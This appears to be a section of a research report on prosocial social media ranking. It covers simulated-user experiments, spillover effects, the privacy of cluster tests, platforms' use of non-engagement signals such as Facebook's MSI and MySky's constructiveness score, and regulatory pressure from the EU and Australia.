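In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed real tweets to 13,835 simulated users and found that adding news to feeds increased engagement with news, as it had in a field experiment with people. This is the closest match between simulated and human results, and it supports using simulations to choose which rankings to test first. It provides little evidence about spillovers between groups, because the outcome was each user's own interest in news and the posts came from a fixed collection that the simulated users could not change.

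### Would platform-wide effects be larger?

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts that its rankings would have larger effects if a platform used them for everyone, partly because writers would have less to gain from attacks. It also cites research in which less polarised users liked and shared less polarising posts, so a calmer feed for one person could lead to calmer posts in other people's feeds.

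Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue more broadly that experiments on individuals tend to understate social media's effects on society. Their best example is a Facebook experiment that showed American users which of their friends had voted. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends, so the total was almost six times the direct effect. They add that brief experiments can miss slow changes and that removing a cause may not undo its effect, as when people switched X's algorithm off and kept their opinions.

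The same multiplier would turn a 0.027 SD fall in polarisation into one of about 0.15 SD, but there is little reason to expect it to apply to polarisation. Facebook told people that their friends had voted, and voting is easy to copy, but warmth towards the other party is much harder to see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also accept that some reactions dampen or even reverse an effect. For example, if a platform demoted attacks, the writers might post them on a rival platform or learn to write attacks that the classifier misses.

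An A/B test seems more likely to underestimate than overestimate the effect of demoting hostile posts, because people can't pass on attacks they never see. The size of any underestimate is unknown, since none of the feed experiments described above randomised whole communities. If a test finds no effect on hostility, that isn't evidence of harm, because any spillover it missed could be large or small and could go in either direction.

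### Who can run these tests?

Outside researchers can change feeds with a browser extension, but their volunteers are scattered across a country and make up a tiny share of anyone's audience. To change the feeds of whole towns or friendship groups, they would need the platform's cooperation or a community willing to take part together. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment that used Reddit's separate forums as units, and suggest that the European Union could coordinate larger ones. Platforms have also been restricting researchers' access to data, which Larooij and Törnberg give as one reason for turning to simulations.

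Studying spillovers also takes more personal data than an ordinary test does. Researchers have to know who is connected to whom, which feed each person had and how people feel about the other group. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge consented to having the posts and comments they saw recorded, but the people who wrote them presumably did not. In a divided country, a leaked file that linked friendships to political or religious hostility could endanger people.

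Cluster tests can reduce this risk because the main comparison requires only each cluster's total or average. The platform could keep the map of friendships, a separate survey organisation could keep the individual answers, and researchers could receive one average per town. The towns would have to be large enough that nobody could work out a single person's answer, and averages for small minorities might have to stay unpublished.

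Consent is harder to arrange when a whole town gets a new feed. People can refuse a survey or a browser extension, but they will still meet neighbours whose feeds have changed. Platforms already impose such changes whenever they launch a new ranking, usually without asking anyone. A public announcement and an independent review beforehand would improve on that, though an announcement could influence how people answer the survey.

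## Have platforms used such measures, and what did it cost them?

Platforms have used many measures besides engagement, but they have mostly kept the ones that help bring users back. They have been less likely to keep measures of harm to other people, because using these can reduce visits or cause political trouble and brings the company little benefit.

### The commercial case for engagement

Platform leaders care most about retention, meaning whether people keep using the service. They usually track it by counting how many people are active each day. According to Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement*, individual teams often have targets for short-term engagement, but leaders would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small gain in retention.

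Ranked feeds keep users on a platform longer than chronological ones. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the public results. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the platform had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiments, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

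These tests compared chronological order with each platform's full ranking system, which uses much more than predicted engagement. They are good evidence that ranking is more profitable than chronological order, but they don't show that engagement is the most profitable thing to rank by.

### Which alternatives pay?

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven platforms and former staff of an eighth. The discussion was off the record, so the paper describes what the participants believed and then lists the available public evidence, which doesn't always match those beliefs.

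| Does it raise retention? | Public evidence in 2024 | Private accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted engagement | The chronological-feed tests above | Several platforms saw the effect last for months or years |
| Quality scores | A leaked Facebook test and a YouTube executive's account | Participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score help |
| Surveys about single posts | Nothing clear | Several platforms had at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention |
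| Diverse engagement | Nothing direct, though a leaked Facebook study links it to quality | Participants commonly thought it went with quality |

A quality score rates a post, for example as clickbait or as informative, regardless of who is viewing it. Facebook stopped using many of these scores to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. Similarly, when YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

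A company that runs only short tests would have rejected both policies. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years, told Hendrix (2024) that it is hard to convince colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that most platforms don't keep a comparison group for longer than a business quarter. A quarter might be just long enough to notice YouTube's recovery, but not Facebook's.

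The evidence on surveys has improved since 2024. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a 2026 study at Meta that asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for "more posts like this". A model predicted everyone else's answers, and Meta moved videos up or down the ranking based on those predictions. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026%), or about three extra visits in every 10,000. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36%. The gain in visits is tiny, and the survey question is almost directly about retention, so the result doesn't show that other survey questions would also increase visits.

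Meta also adopted a broader question for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking viewers how well a video matched their interests and using predicted answers as one input to the ranking. In tests on more than 10 million users, total engagement rose by 5.2%. This is the clearest recent case of a large platform adding surveys to its ranking, but the question doesn't measure social harm, since a video mocking a minority could still match a viewer's interests.

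The case for diverse engagement is more indirect. In 2020, Facebook studied comment ranking and found that comments that drew reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that pleased one side. Ranking them higher was associated with less engagement with bullying and more helpful and respectful language. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence about quality, but it doesn't show that the ranking brought people back more often or that readers came to like the other side more.

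Cunningham argues that clickbait and scams attract clicks but eventually drive people away, whereas hate speech and partisan attacks often draw people in and keep them. If he is right, a platform has a commercial reason to remove clickbait but may lose users if it removes hostile posts. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, time on platform fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X, so the loss isn't inevitable.

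### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked documents to show that the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually leave.

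Facebook measured success with a points system called meaningful social interactions, or MSI:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emotional reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The company then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Before that adjustment, a post that drew 20 significant comments in an argument got 600 points, as many as a post with 600 likes.

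Time on Facebook did fall, but tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. There is less evidence of the promised benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months. Another internal test found 0.5% more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction, but in repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse.

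Facebook launched the change for everyone, which gave writers a reason to adapt. The feed experiments on small groups couldn't test this effect. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that divisive posts were spreading while the company's other work struggled.

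These accounts have weaknesses. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, so it had its own reasons to complain, and politics in Poland and Spain was changing anyway. But similar complaints came from Taiwan and India, and Facebook's own data scientists reached the same conclusion about politics and news.

One of several proposed fixes was to stop boosting posts that the algorithm predicted would attract comments and shares as they passed down long chains of reshares. In early tests on political and health posts, this reduced false content, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it to others. According to a memo by the employee who briefed him, the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI (meaningful social interactions) in the name of well-being, but the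 measure now limited which safety changes the company would make.

Facebook went further in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher in the feed. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also used a modified ranking for political and health content.

### "Good for the world" or "bad for the world"?

Facebook also surveyed users about harm to others, asking whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*). Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The company trained a model to predict these ratings and ranked posts with the worst predicted ratings lower.

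The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. Engineers then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. Roose and colleagues don't report how much visits fell under the first version, so outsiders can't judge how much engagement the company refused to give up. A Facebook spokesman told them that the company never decides on a change to the feed based only on its effect on time spent.

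Cunningham and colleagues cite a claim by former employees that Facebook chose the question's wording because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. The survey is easier to defend because the company can demote a post that users themselves call bad for the world without appearing to judge its politics. But the question may have served mainly as a substitute for a misinformation classifier.

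Political objections stopped or narrowed other projects, according to employees who spoke to Roose and colleagues. One was a classifier for "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but provoke many hateful comments. Facebook applied it to groups but not to public pages, reportedly because it would mostly have affected right-wing publishers there. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, disputed this, saying that publishers might be unfairly penalized for their followers' comments and that opponents could hurt a page by filling it with abuse. Both are reasonable worries about any score that depends on how other people respond.

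After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers, as one of the emergency changes described earlier. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen said the company had never planned to make the change permanent.

In a later test in 2022, Facebook trained a model on clicks on the small X that removes a post from the feed, and used it in ranking. Such negative feedback is much easier to collect than survey answers, but it is rare, at about 0.5% of the volume of positive reactions. Even so, the share of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, and survey ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. However, people can also use the X against posts they merely disagree with.

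### Twitter and Pinterest

Twitter came closest to looking for a direct measure of how people treat each other. In March 2018, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, invited outside researchers to propose ways to measure the health of conversation on Twitter. The company received more than 230 proposals and chose two that July. One team, led from Leiden University, planned to study echo chambers and to distinguish rudeness from intolerance. The other, led from Oxford, planned to study whether exposure to people with different backgrounds and views reduced prejudice. Neither kind of measure appears in the value model that X publishes today.

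Pinterest, where people collect images and ideas, has been more open about its alternatives to engagement. It produced a guide to them with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety. The guide's subjects include emotional well-being, retention and the use of AI to rate quality, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. Social Media Today quotes Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, on the danger of promoting "the car crash we can't look away from".

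Pinterest surveys users about qualities such as inspiration and personal relevance, and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch. Because its users come for recipes and home decoration, Pinterest has less to lose than X by demoting angry political posts. Its surveys measure what users get out of a post but not how the post affects other people.

### Feeds built for bridging

Some smaller services have gone further. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the video platform Dailymotion launched a home feed in 2023 that added videos with a different opinion on subjects a user already liked. Sparkable, a non-profit network, ranks posts by the approval of users who have previously disagreed.

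The most developed current example is MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Researchers from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge started the project under the name GreenEarth (Stray 2026, *GreenEarth is now MySky*). By August 2026 the feed had more than 60,000 daily users.

MySky scores each post for predicted engagement and for how constructive it is, meaning whether it shows qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity or respect. Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), in *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*, adds that anger and strong disagreement can also count as constructive. By default, the two scores have equal weight:

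score = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × constructiveness

Users can change both weights, the mix of sources and the amount of politics, and a panel explains why each post appeared. These controls may get little use, since Cunningham and colleagues found that on most platforms only a few percent of users touch such settings. In a Meta test, 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts, but when Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. MySky's default weights will therefore probably matter far more than the option to change them.

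The team has published its code and wants other platforms to copy it. AT Protocol's *MySky* says running the whole system costs thousands of dollars a month, because the system has to process every post on the network, and offers developers a shared service instead. A company could easily afford that, so the technology is no longer much of an obstacle. But MySky is a university research project that people choose to join, and those who choose a constructive feed may be the ones who least need it. Its popularity therefore doesn't show that an advertising business could switch all its users without losing money.

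### What would make a company pay?

User demand, the simplest incentive, is unreliable here. Cunningham writes that platforms have often been disappointed to find that users quite like content the company considers sensitive. Ranking by what users say they want wouldn't protect other people much either, since in the audit by Milli and colleagues it mostly removed attacks on the users' own side.

Advertisers have more power because they provide most of the money. But *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023), written partly by Instagram staff, explains that advertisers often focus on keeping their ads away from harmful content. A platform can satisfy them by moving the ad and leaving the hateful post where it is. Advertisers' collective influence has also weakened. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an industry group that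 Arcamona and colleagues cite as an example of advertisers pressing for common standards, closed in 2024 after X sued it.

A different business model could change the incentives inside a company. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that platforms often tie employees' performance reviews to engagement, and that new kinds of feed appear more often at companies that don't depend on ordinary advertising. But charging for subscriptions wouldn't necessarily improve social outcomes, because subscribers pay for lasting value to themselves, which an angry political forum could provide.

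Outside indices could put pressure on companies by comparing their platforms. The *Polarization Footprint Methodology* (2025), from the peacebuilding organisation Build Up, combines three components of affective polarisation into one measure. Tech and Social Cohesion's *How Polarizing Is Your Feed?* reports results for the attitudes people express, the norms they enforce and whether groups see the same material. On X and YouTube, users were in almost completely separate bubbles, while Facebook users were much less divided. For YouTube and TikTok, the analysis covered captions, comments and descriptions but not the videos, a serious gap. Such scores also depend on who uses a platform as well as how it ranks content. Still, Meta has compared its users' experiences with those on competing services, so companies do pay attention to where they stand against competitors.

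Legal pressure has produced changes that voluntary measures did not. Meta said for years that making its apps much safer would break them, then agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when almost all US state attorneys general confronted it (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*).

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Australia's government plans to make algorithmic feeds opt-in. Because people rarely change settings, this could greatly reduce the use of ranked feeds. But the plan regulates how feeds are sorted rather than the outcomes. In Twitter's long-running test, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in chronological feeds than in ranked ones, although people with chronological feeds saw fewer posts in total. The 2020 experiments found no effect on polarisation.

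The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating results. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create, and must do so at least once a year. These risks include any actual or foreseeable negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". The platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute, take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and pay for independent audits. They must also offer at least one feed that doesn't use personal profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

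The Act doesn't define civic discourse or set a metric for it. A platform can describe its rules, staffing and election policies without surveying anyone about how they view opposing groups. Australia's plan doesn't call for such a survey either, so neither requires a company to find out whether its feed is increasing hostility between groups.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants lawmakers to require publicly audited assessments of algorithms' long-term effects. A practical place to start would be users' reports of their experiences. Meta has surveyed users about whether they had encountered bullying, inflammatory posts and other problems in the past seven days, and Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes often shift such answers. Effects on broad attitudes are harder to detect, because ranking changes typically move them by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A company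 could therefore run an ordinary A/B test and truthfully report no detectable effect on polarisation. A useful rule would have to specify the test as well as the survey question, including a minimum number of responses and a comparison between whole regions.
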